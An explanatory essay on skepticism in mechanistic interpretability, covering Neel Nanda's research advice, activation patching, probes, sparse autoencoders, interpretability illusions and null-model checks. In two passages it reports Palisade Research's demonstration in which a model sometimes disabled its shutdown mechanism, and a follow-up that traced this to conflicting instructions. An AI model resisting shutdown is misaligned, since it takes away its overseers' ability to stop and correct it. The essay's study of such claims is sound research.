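# Skepticism About One's Own Results in Mechanistic Interpretability

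## What does Neel Nanda advise, and why would an exciting result be more likely to be false?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network produces its outputs, using the numbers inside it as evidence. A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training process, rather than an engineer, sets them by adjusting them repeatedly until the network predicts text well. As a result, engineers can look at every number and follow every step of the arithmetic but can't tell what any of it means. Researchers in the field propose meanings, such as that one component looks up facts about landmarks or that a certain pattern of numbers marks a request as harmful, and then look for evidence.

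It is easy to come up with proposals of this kind and to find evidence that seems to support them. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, advises researchers to assume their results are false until serious attempts to refute them have failed, and to be most suspicious of exciting results.

### The basic tools

An *activation* is a number, or a list of numbers, that a network computes while processing an input. When a model processes the words "The Colosseum is in", each of its layers (the successive stages of calculation) produces a long list of numbers for every word or word fragment. Activations change from one input to the next, unlike the model's parameters.

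Researchers often treat such a list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A *direction* is a weighted combination of activations, and models often seem to store concepts as directions. Moving the point in one direction might correspond to happier text, and moving it in another might correspond to a noun instead of a verb. A *subspace* is the set of all combinations of several directions, such as a plane in which a model arranges the days of the week in a circle. In a 2025 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Nanda described a study led by Andy Arditi, whom he had supervised. It found that a single direction governs whether a model refuses a request.

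A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads a concept from a model's activations. To build one for harmful requests, a researcher runs the model on harmful and harmless prompts, records the activations, and fits the weighted sum that best separates the two groups. The probe may pick up information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. Nanda made this point in a 2023 podcast interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, where he described probing as purely correlational.

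*Activation patching* tests which of a model's internal activations cause its output. The researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another and observes how the output changes. In February 2023, Nanda explained the method on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, using one sentence about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. The researcher runs the model on the Colosseum sentence, replaces one activation with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run, and checks whether the answer changes from Rome to Paris. Most replacements don't change the answer. The few that do show that the relevant information is at the last fragment of the word "Colosseum" in the early layers and moves to the last word of the sentence over a later band of layers.

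*Ablation* means removing or neutralizing part of a model or method to see whether it mattered, and the results can mislead. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, studied how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, handles a simple grammatical task. It found an attention head (a component that moves information between words) that contributed heavily to the right answer. When the researchers set that head's output to zero, a head in the next layer took over its function and the model did about as well as before, so anyone relying on ablation alone would have concluded that the first head didn't matter.

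A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a second network that learns to break activations into many rarely active components, in the hope that each will have a distinct meaning. Almost all text has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, so a component that is usually silent and occasionally strong could plausibly represent it. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance. They read the passages where a component is active and guess a label, which can be wrong because rarity is only a proxy for meaning. In an example Nanda gave 80,000 Hours, an SAE that already has a component for "elephant" may learn another for words that start with E except "elephant", which is rarer than the natural concept of words that start with E but much less useful.

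A *steering vector* is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behavior. A steering vector for happiness might be the average activation on cheerful prompts minus the average on sad ones. Anthropic did something similar with an SAE component for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the altered model listed the bridge among the ingredients for spaghetti and meatballs.

All of these tools return numbers, and often striking pictures, whether or not the researcher's explanation is right.

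### How Nanda has put the advice

On AXRP in February 2023, Nanda said that one of the field's most important skills is the ability to "aggressively red-team your results", which means searching for ways one's own finding could be false. He was discussing how researchers were announcing circuits, parts of a network that carry out particular tasks, without an agreed standard for what counts as finding one. He considered activation patching strong evidence, but thought that labeling a neuron (a single unit of the network) from the texts that activate it most was only suggestive. He cited a study of the language model BERT in which a neuron's apparent meaning changed depending on which collection of texts researchers used.

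The interview with The Inside View, also from 2023, is more about temperament. Nanda described three modes of research. In one, he has a guess and tries to confirm it. In another, the experiments are going so well that he worries about wishful thinking and tries to disprove the guess. In the third, which he calls gaining surface area, he plots things and follows his curiosity about a system he doesn't yet understand. He said this last mode, the least skeptical of the three, had been the most productive for him. He also complained that people often compute a number, decide that it is large, and never check what shuffled data or random guessing would have given.

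Two posts from April 2025 state these habits as a general position. In *My Research Process*, Nanda (2025) wrote that many research insights are false by default and that avoiding them takes constant effort, partly because "Insufficient skepticism doesn't feel like insufficient skepticism from the inside." He estimated that at least half of papers are basically useless because their authors weren't skeptical enough. One of his most common reasons for dismissing a paper is that he can see a simple, boring explanation for the observations that the authors never tested. His estimate is an experienced reader's judgment rather than a survey result, and it concerns how well papers support their conclusions more than whether those conclusions are true, since a poorly supported conclusion can still be correct.

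By his July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda had added skepticism to his short list of research principles, alongside simplicity, trying the obvious thing first and testing methods on practical tasks. He said that by default "every hypothesis is bullshit", because most things are false and intuition is too weak to pick out the true ones. He used one of his own papers as an example. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, he and his colleagues studied small networks trained on group composition, a generalized kind of arithmetic that includes combining one reshuffling of objects with another. He started with a complex hypothesis, found evidence for it, and published. A second paper then showed that the account was partly right but missed several important things, and a third found gaps in both. Nanda said he thought he believed the third but wasn't entirely sure.

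Nanda put this most sharply in September 2025, in his advice to people entering the field: "Excitement is evidence of bullshit." This treats a researcher's excitement about a finding as a reason to doubt it, beyond the doubt that results in general deserve. He recommended deep skepticism until the researcher has tried really hard to falsify the result and run out of ideas. Over the same year, his team was moving away from completely reverse-engineering models and toward practical problems, a shift that Nanda (2025) described in December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

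### How much doubt at which stage

Nanda advises different amounts of doubt at different stages of a project. *How I Think About My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025) divides research into ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation, each with its own goal.

During ideation, the researcher is choosing a problem and has no result to doubt yet. Nanda mostly asks for judgment about which questions matter and knowledge of what others have found. Some skepticism about the literature is still needed at this stage. He warns newcomers that many papers are misleading or false, and a project that extends one of them starts with its error.

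Exploration is for gaining information, often before anyone knows the right question. The typical failure at this stage is to fix on one or two ideas when, in Nanda's view, most of the probability should be on "something I haven't thought of yet". In an example from the Inside View interview, a team had trained a network to predict moves in the board game Othello and wanted to know whether it represented the board. Linear probes for "this square is black" failed, so the team turned to nonlinear ones. Nanda later found that the network did store the board along simple directions, but these encoded whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Testing the "black" direction more rigorously would not have uncovered this, because the discovery required thinking of a different variable.

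Nanda says that too much skepticism does damage during exploration. A researcher who refuses to follow up a promising idea until it is proven will struggle to design the experiments that could prove or refute it. He comes up with experiments by imagining that a hypothesis is true, working out what else would have to be true, and seeing which of those consequences he can check, which requires taking an unproven idea seriously for a while. Believing something false for a few days does little harm if the researcher keeps gathering varied evidence and trying to disprove the belief. A close study of a single prompt is therefore good exploration, even though it is weak evidence for a general claim. Nanda thinks that junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they should already have a clear hypothesis and an obvious next step, when they are still exploring and need neither.

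Nanda calls for more skepticism once a researcher has a hypothesis specific enough to write down. In this understanding stage, researchers have to convince themselves that the hypothesis is true or false, which he says takes a "deep commitment to skepticism of your results". He advises them to gather more quantitative evidence and, where case studies are unavoidable, to pick them at random, because it is easy to cherry-pick without noticing. He makes an exception for claims that something exists, since one example is enough to establish them. He also advises asking whether an observation was more likely under hypothesis A or hypothesis B, because almost any observation will agree with a favorite hypothesis considered alone.

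The bar for evidence is highest during distillation, the write-up stage. Readers are more skeptical than the author and haven't seen the months of small experiments, so the author's own conviction isn't enough. Nanda therefore recommends spending a lot of time on red-teaming at this point. Sometimes things turn out to be messier than the author thought and the project goes back a stage or two, which he regards as normal.

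### The Bayesian argument

Nanda's reason for distrusting exciting results takes him two sentences. Most true results are not exciting, he writes, while a fair number of false ones are, so excitement should lower a researcher's confidence. Spelled out, the argument looks like this:

1. Most of the hypotheses that a researcher could form about a network are false.
2. Exciting hypotheses are true less often than hypotheses in general.
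3. False hypotheses sometimes pass tests.
4. So, among hypotheses that have passed the same test, the exciting ones are more often false.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the effect. Let p be the prior, meaning the probability that the hypothesis is true before the test. Let a be the chance that a true hypothesis gives a positive result, and b the chance that a false one does. After a positive result, the probability that the hypothesis is true is

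p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

The figures in this example are made up. Suppose that true hypotheses give a positive result 80% of the time and false ones 20% of the time, and that 30% of all hypotheses in some line of work are true, but only 5% of the exciting ones are. Researchers test 1,000 hypotheses from each pool. They then put the exciting ones that gave positive results through two further tests, which true hypotheses pass 90% of the time and false ones 20% of the time.

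| Hypotheses still standing | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the general pool, after the first test | 240 | 140 | 63% |
| Exciting, after the first test | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| Exciting, after a second test | 36 | 38 | 49% |
| Exciting, after a third test | 32.4 | 7.6 | 81% |

After the same positive result, a hypothesis from the general pool is more likely true than not, while the odds are nearly five to one against an exciting one. It takes two more good tests to bring the exciting hypothesis to 81%. The example also contains Nanda's own version of the argument. For the prior to drop from 30% to 5%, excitement has to be about eight times as common among false hypotheses as among true ones. If the ratio is closer to two, the prior drops much less.

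The third premise matters a lot in interpretability because one observation often fits several explanations. Nanda's example for 80,000 Hours was a well-known paper from David Bau's research group, which edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the edited model gave train directions to Rome. It would give those directions whether the edit had replaced the original fact or had left it in place and added a stronger signal for "Rome". Later work found a question that distinguishes the two explanations. If a prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born, the edited model may answer Rome. That answer would be expected if the edit had added a strong signal for "Rome", but not if it had cleanly replaced one fact. In the formula, b was high for the train directions and low for the Obama question.

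### Where the premises can fail

The second premise uses "exciting" in two senses. A result can be exciting because it is improbable or because it would have important consequences if true, and only improbability lowers the prior. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, published a demonstration in which a model working through easy math problems learned that it would soon be shut down and sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism. Nanda thought this might be real self-preservation, while his manager thought the explanation would turn out to be boring. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, a researcher on Nanda's team, read the model's written reasoning and suspected a conflict between its instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When he told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the resistance fell to zero. The alarming interpretation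 was wrong in this case, but its importance had been an excellent reason to test it, not a reason to doubt it beforehand. If the team had discounted the claim just because it was dramatic, it would have been right by luck, and the same habit would eventually lead it to ignore a real danger.

An improbable result needs more evidence, but some have it and are true. One example is Nanda's best-known finding, that a small network had learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, by turning numbers into angles and combining them with trigonometric identities. He has said that he had no idea this was there until he looked. He has also called it the algorithm he is most confident really exists inside a network, because he could follow the trigonometry through the network's internal numbers.

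The 20% false positive rate is too low for any researcher who searches first and forms the hypothesis afterwards. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads. If each had an independent 1% chance of showing some striking but meaningless pattern, the chance that at least one would show it is about 76%. If we replace 20% with 76% in the first test and change nothing else, an exciting hypothesis has about a 5% chance of being true after a positive result, the same as before the test. The problem is larger with SAEs, since Nanda puts a common size at around 100,000 components, of which about a thousand would look striking at the same 1% rate. A pattern found this way is still fine to investigate, but the search that found it can't also serve as the test of it.

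The value of b is hard to estimate because it averages over all the ways the hypothesis could be false, including ones nobody has thought of. Nanda thinks explicit numbers are usually overkill. A hypothesis can also be partly right, as the account in *A Toy Model of Universality* was.

The rise from 17% to 81% also assumes that a false hypothesis that passes one test is no more likely to pass the next. Tests that share a flaw violate this assumption. If a flaw that lets a false hypothesis pass the second test is certain to let it pass the third, the share of true hypotheses stays near 49% however many times the test is repeated. When Nanda's team built linear probes for harmful requests, the first dataset contained spurious correlations, which are accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe can score well on such data by detecting prompt length, for example,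 and it will keep scoring well on new examples from the same source. The team cleaned the data and found that the probes still worked on unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Similarly, it took a different kind of text to cast doubt on the BERT neuron's first label, because more text from the same collection would only have confirmed it. Even activation patching can produce an illusion when researchers apply it to subspaces.

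## How can an interpretation look convincing and still be wrong?

An interpretability illusion is evidence that appears to support an explanation of a model's internals but does not. It can arise when researchers observe a model, by running it on ordinary text and recording its activations, or when they intervene on it, by changing an activation and recording the new output. Observation misleads when the text is too narrow a sample, so different text can expose the error. An intervention can mislead by putting the network into a state it never reaches by itself, and in that case testing on more text may only seem to confirm the wrong explanation.

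### A neuron with three meanings

The standard example of an observational illusion is the BERT neuron whose apparent meaning changed with the text used to study it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, a question-answering dataset built from Wikipedia, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They ran BERT on every sentence and recorded 768 numbers from its final layer, treating each as a neuron. For a given neuron, they read the ten sentences from each source that activated it most. When such sentences share a property, researchers usually infer that the neuron detects it.

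For neuron 221, the top Quora questions asked what songs meant, including one by Eric Clapton and one by Johnny Cash. In the question-answering dataset, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In the novels, the top sentences described characters taking objects out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Each pattern is clear, and a researcher who looked at only one collection would have had little reason to doubt the pattern there.

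To see how common this was, the team had two annotators judge each set of ten sentences without telling them whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a randomly chosen neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

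Each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four collections. The most damaging result is that the top sentences for random directions, which are random weighted combinations of neurons, looked as coherent as those for single neurons, even though there is no reason to expect such combinations to mean anything. A clear pattern in the top ten sentences is therefore poor evidence that a neuron represents a concept. However, the sample was small and came from the final layer of a single model, and the team checked two earlier layers only informally.

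Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. The four collections occupy different regions of the space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction come from a different region for each collection. The ten most extreme sentences are also often neighbors, and because BERT places similar sentences close together, they resemble one another whichever direction the researcher picked. The annotators may also have imagined some patterns, since one found 1.6 per direction and another found 0.56.

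"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" distinguishes three ways in which BERT might represent a concept. A *local* concept is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which the concept becomes more common. A *dataset-level* concept has such a direction, but only within the region that one dataset's sentences occupy. A *global* concept has a direction that holds across the whole embedding space.

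To look for global directions, the team split the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs passed this test, against 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% passed in all four collections, though that is still far more than would do so by chance. So global directions do exist, and a neuron can carry information that its top ten sentences don't reveal, but the words that passed most often were common ones such as "can", "is" and "she".

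### How patching can create an effect

Researchers usually address the weakness of observation by intervening on the model. They change an activation and, if the output changes, infer that the activation matters. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this inference can fail when researchers copy only part of an activation.

Let a_A and a_B be a component's activations on inputs A and B, and let v be a direction of length one. The projections p_A = v · a_A and p_B = v · a_B measure how far each activation extends along v. Patching from A into B along v gives

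patched a_B = a_B + (p_A − p_B) v,

and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. The patch can only work if p_A and p_B differ and if movement along v affects the output. It is natural to conclude that v carries the concept in normal use, but v can meet the two conditions by combining two unrelated directions. A *disconnected* direction varies with the concept but has no effect on the output. A *dormant* direction would affect the output if it changed, but it stays constant on normal inputs. When v is the sum of the two, the disconnected part determines how far the patch moves the activation, and the dormant part converts that movement into a change of output.

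A network with three hidden units is enough to show this. On input x its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is x. The first unit is disconnected, because its weight is zero. The second is dormant, because it is always zero. Only the third carries the signal. Here is a patch from an input of 3 into an input of 1, along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

1. The hidden states are (3, 0, 3) and (1, 0, 1).
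2. Their projections on v are 3/√2 and 1/√2, which differ by √2.
3. Adding √2 × v, which is (1, 1, 0), to the second state gives (2, 1, 1).
4. The output is 0 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3.

The output has changed from 1 to 3, just as if the network had received a 3, but the third unit still holds 1. Copying the first two units in full gives (3, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. The direction therefore has an effect that the two units together don't have. This is because patching along the perpendicular direction, (1, −1, 0)/√2, lowers the output from 1 to −1, and the two effects cancel when a researcher copies both units.

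### The same mechanism in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this mechanism in GPT-2 Small, using prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The correct next word is Mary, the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to select the other name. The signal travels through the *residual stream*, the running total that every layer adds its output to.

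The team used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the answer in the desired way. They trained one direction in the residual stream after layer 8 and another inside that layer's MLP, a block of neurons that the earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name and how often the model switched to the repeated name. A reduction of 100% means the preference disappeared on average.

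| What the researchers copied | Reduction in preference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Trained MLP direction, minus its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Trained residual direction, minus its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

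Copying the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right answer, yet copying a single direction inside it removed nearly half of the model's preference for that answer. Most of that effect depended on the direction's disconnected part, which has no effect on anything later in the model. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions are disconnected in this way. The team tested the direction on names, objects and a sentence template that they had not used in training, which rules out simple overfitting but also means that a fresh test set, the usual protection against a false result, would have confirmed the illusion. They found a stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

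Their other case concerns facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. Interventions on trained MLP directions could make it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Again the effect disappeared without the disconnected part, and copying the whole MLP activation did very little. In layers 20 to 35, these interventions closely matched the weight edits from the well-known Eiffel Tower study. This could explain a puzzling 2023 finding by Peter Hase and colleagues that such edits succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. A successful edit shows that a layer can change the answer, but not that the fact was stored there.

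Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream rather than inside an MLP, because everything that earlier layers contribute at a given word has to pass through the residual stream. They also recommend gathering evidence beyond the final output. They removed the disconnected part of their direction and patched again, compared how much each part of the direction varied on normal inputs, and traced which components produced and used the direction. Their residual direction did well on these tests. Its cosine similarity to the direction that most affects the later heads was 0.78, where 1 would mean identical and two random directions would score about 0.03.

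### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended DAS, which several of them had developed, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agreed that directions of this kind will be common inside MLPs, but regarded them as facts about a network's geometry rather than illusions.

One objection from Wu and colleagues concerns the test of removing the disconnected part. In the three-unit network, the direction (0, 0, 1) carries the signal. It splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output weights cancel, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 3 into 1 along the second piece alone gives 1.4 rather than 3, so the test appears to reject the correct direction. This happens because the second piece is left at its shortened length. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling it to make matters worse, but at length one, which the patching formula requires,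 the output reaches 3. Starting from (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 3, because a network with one output has only one direction left once the disconnected part is removed. The three-unit network therefore can't show whether the test works. GPT-2's MLP leaves 768 dimensions, enough for the test to be informative, though not conclusive by itself.

They also considered the evidence from GPT-2 weak. In their view, a search that yields a direction switching only 4.2% of answers has found nothing, and a researcher who looked only at switched answers would not have been fooled. They pointed out that a drop in the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50% in preference, even though the model's behavior doesn't change. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component rarely switches an answer, since four heads produce the position signal and three others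 are mainly responsible for using it. Both points are reasonable, but the contrast between 46.7% for one direction and −8% for the whole MLP still needs an explanation on either view.

Their criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. The team trained each direction on a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair, whereas the name experiment used separate test data. A direction trained this way only has to produce one answer, and there may be many ways to do that. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about directions trained on many examples.

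The reply doesn't refute the mechanism, but whether to call it an illusion depends on the question. For a researcher who wants to know what a network can do under intervention, the MLP direction is a real discovery. But it is misleading about how the network normally chooses a name, because normal inputs barely change its dormant part. Makelov and colleagues concede that they have no general definition of a true explanation, and that the MLP might contain two real signals that cancel. They consider such cancellation unlikely because these directions should exist in almost any MLP between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all of those MLPs contained signals that cancel almost exactly. This is a good argument about MLPs in general, but it can't rule out cancellation in a particular one.

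### Whole components and backup heads

On AXRP in February 2023, Nanda called activation patching "extremely good evidence". He was talking about copying a whole activation, and the paper he co-wrote later that year is about copying a subspace, so the two positions are compatible. In the name experiment, patching the whole MLP gave a more accurate impression of its role than patching a subspace did.

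Interventions on whole components can mislead in the opposite direction, as with the attention head in GPT-2 Small that looked unimportant because another head replaced it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the original study of the name task, uses the term "Name Mover Heads" for the heads that normally output the remaining name and "Backup Name Mover Heads" for their replacements.

Nanda explained on AXRP that the researchers knew the deleted head mattered because patching had shown its importance and because its direct contribution to the model's final scores strongly favored the correct name. After the deletion, the backup head changed, and another head stopped suppressing the correct name. Like the dormant direction, the backup heads show that a network under intervention can behave differently from the network the researcher wants to explain.

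### Do these illusions affect current methods?

Searching in the residual stream, the main safeguard from 2023, is not enough. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) trained DAS directions at many points in the residual streams of six small language models and compared the effect of patching each direction with that of patching the entire activation at the same point. The trained direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 points. At 4,300 points, it changed the output even though patching the entire activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. The direction's effects at these 4,300 points were mostly small, with a median of 4% of the change from replacing the whole input.

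Part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole if the rest pushes the output the other way, as happens with the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 in the three-unit network. DAS tends to find such parts because its usual training objective rewards a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of the entire activation instead, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend reporting the entire activation's effect next to that of any learned direction. But this comparison measures only size, so it would miss the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, whose effect equals that of the full state. An excess also does not prove that a direction is wrong, since the residual direction that Makelov and colleagues validated has a larger effect than the whole residual stream.

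If the objective is the main cause, methods that don't reward a large effect should be safer. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes one that selects subspaces by their statistical independence from one another, then patches them in the residual stream. Computing a direction as the difference between two averages, as with the one that governs refusal, doesn't reward a large effect either. Outside the name task, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the effects of patching such directions added up to 0.88 of the effect of patching the entire activations. This figure may not apply to steering or ablation.

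More generally, many interventions create activations that the network would not produce by itself. In the three-unit network, every normal state has the form (x, 0, x), so (2, 1, 1) never occurs normally. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that interventions using difference-of-averages directions, SAEs and DAS shifted activations away from normal ones. A shift is harmless if later computation ignores it and harmful if it activates a pathway that is normally inactive. Their results show that interventions commonly produce unnatural activations in language models, but they demonstrated the harmful kind in synthetic examples, so the results don't show that most of these activations mislead researchers.

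The observational illusion can also affect SAEs, because researchers label their components much as the BERT team labeled neurons. According to *DECODE* (2026), SAEs have too many components for people to label by hand, and the language models that researchers use instead are prone to unfaithful explanations. An accurate label can also be uninformative. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that one description may fit many components and so fail to identify any one of them. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Li, Srinivas and colleagues found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the input can alter an SAE's concept readings while barely affecting the model's own activations.

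The figure of 2.5 patterns per neuron doesn't apply to SAEs, whose training is meant to produce components with fewer meanings. But a label based on the examples that activate a component most strongly in one collection of text is still untested on weaker activations and other kinds of text.

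## Which checks should a researcher run before believing a result?

It makes sense to start with easy checks that could quickly settle whether the result is real. Bugs come first because a bug can invalidate everything built on it. Boring explanations that a quick experiment can rule out come next. Comparisons with random networks and rival methods take longer, so they come last.

### Bugs and bad data

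Chat models expect special markers around each turn of a conversation, and these markers differ between models. Nanda warns that the wrong format may make a model only slightly worse, so a researcher can miss the error while it corrupts the results. He suggests running the model on a standard test and comparing its score with the official one. A clearly lower score indicates a setup error. Even if the scores match, the rest of the code may still contain errors, such as reading activations from the wrong token (a word or fragment of a word).

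Nanda also recommends that researchers rewrite key experiments by hand before publishing if a language model wrote most of the code. This catches implementation mistakes, but a faithful rewrite of a badly designed experiment will produce the same wrong result.

Errors in the data are as common as errors in the code. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Nanda's team built probes for harmful requests using harmful and harmless examples from different public datasets. One of the SAE components that best separated the two sets seemed to respond to question marks. The team then noticed that only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without detecting harm. Reading the data would also have revealed this, but it is less likely to reveal a subtle statistical difference spread over thousands of examples.

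### Looking for a boring explanation

Before testing a hypothesis, Nanda sets a five-minute timer and lists ways it could be false. He also suggests writing out the best case for it and looking for the weakest step, or imagining an obnoxious skeptic who rejects every argument. He adds that a researcher could show the argument to a language model, say that a friend wrote it and ask for brutal feedback, although he doubts that this will work. The researcher then needs to test each objection with an experiment. According to Nanda, novices often overlook dull explanations, such as that a model's first MLP matters enormously on every input and has no special role in the prompt they are studying. Running the same experiment on unrelated prompts would show this.

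In Palisade Research's shutdown experiment, a model sometimes disabled the mechanism meant to shut it down. Self-preservation could explain this, but so could a more mundane cause, confusion over conflicting instructions. More runs with the same prompt could not have separated the two explanations, but changing the prompt was an easy test. If the prompt says that allowing the shutdown takes priority, the confusion should disappear, while a strong drive to survive should still cause some resistance. Rajamanoharan made this change and the resistance fell to zero. Nanda has said that the project started with simple methods of this kind, which don't use the model's internals, and never needed anything more complex.

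The result is evidence against a strong drive to survive in that setting. A weak preference for survival that a clear order can override would have produced the same result, and other models or prompts might behave differently. Also, if a behavior never occurs in n independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 3% for 100 runs.

### Null models

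A null model is a case with nothing to find, so running a method on one shows what false results the method produces. In the best-known example, from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

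Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, did something similar with a BERT with random weights. They ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged each sentence's activations. Several of the main directions of variation correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted the review's sentiment better than chance.

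The comparison with the salmon is inexact because the random BERT received the reviews, whereas no information about the photographs reached the salmon's brain. Even random weights give "terrible" and "wonderful" different activations, and averaging the activations over a sentence preserves some information about which words it contained. The probe may therefore have found a real signal in the text, but it would be a mistake to attribute that signal to something BERT had learned.

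Méloux and colleagues propose running the same analysis on many randomly initialized copies of the network. If B is the number of copies, then

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1).

One experiment used 1,000 IMDb sentences to compare probes on a trained BERT with probes on 20 copies that had random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. When the task was to label parts of speech, probes on the trained model's middle layers were distinguishable from those on the random copies.

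With only 20 random copies, the test can miss real differences. The smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer passes the usual 5% threshold only if it beats all 20. If even one copy does as well as the layer, p rises to 0.095. The sentiment result therefore doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. BERT's advantage over the random copies did grow in its later layers.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the Pythia models, language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions with random weights. A language model wrote a label for each of 100 components per SAE, and the researchers scored each label by how well it predicted where the component was active. In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the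 trained ones. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, and the scores dropped to near chance. So the scores do reflect structure, but that structure can come from the text rather than from what the model learned.

Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores didn't reflect. In the trained models, components in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as they would if they represented more abstract concepts, while those in random networks mostly still responded to only one or a few tokens. The researchers don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

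Retraining the SAE from a different random seed may distinguish trained models from random ones better than label scores do. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights can also get high label scores, but their components don't recur across seeds. Many components from trained models don't recur either. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that only 30% were shared across seeds in one SAE with 131,000 components. A component that doesn't recur may be an artifact of the seed, or it may reflect one of several reasonable ways to divide up the same activations.

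### Replacing parts of the method

Researchers can also test a method by replacing part of it with something random. Nanda's example is RMU, a technique for making a language model unlearn selected knowledge. By his account, the RMU paper originally attributed the effect to a meaningful steering vector, but later work found that a random vector worked just as well, as long as it was large enough to break the model. Testing only whether the model had lost the knowledge would have given no reason to doubt the original explanation.

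In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to SAEs on real language models. An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each component is active, and a decoder, which gives each component a direction. They froze one or the other at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. The restricted SAEs scored close to ordinary ones on how well labels predicted when components were active (0.87 against 0.90), on classification with single components (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

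The limited-movement version, which came closest overall, is less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so each one could become 0.8 times the old direction plus 0.6 times any new direction at right angles to it. That leaves plenty of room to learn in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With frozen decoders, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores rather than a judgment of SAEs.

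They also ran the reverse of a null model by testing SAEs on data with a known answer. They built artificial activations from 3,200 directions and checked whether SAEs could recover those directions. In the more realistic of two settings, three of the four SAE designs found only 7% to 9% of the directions, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

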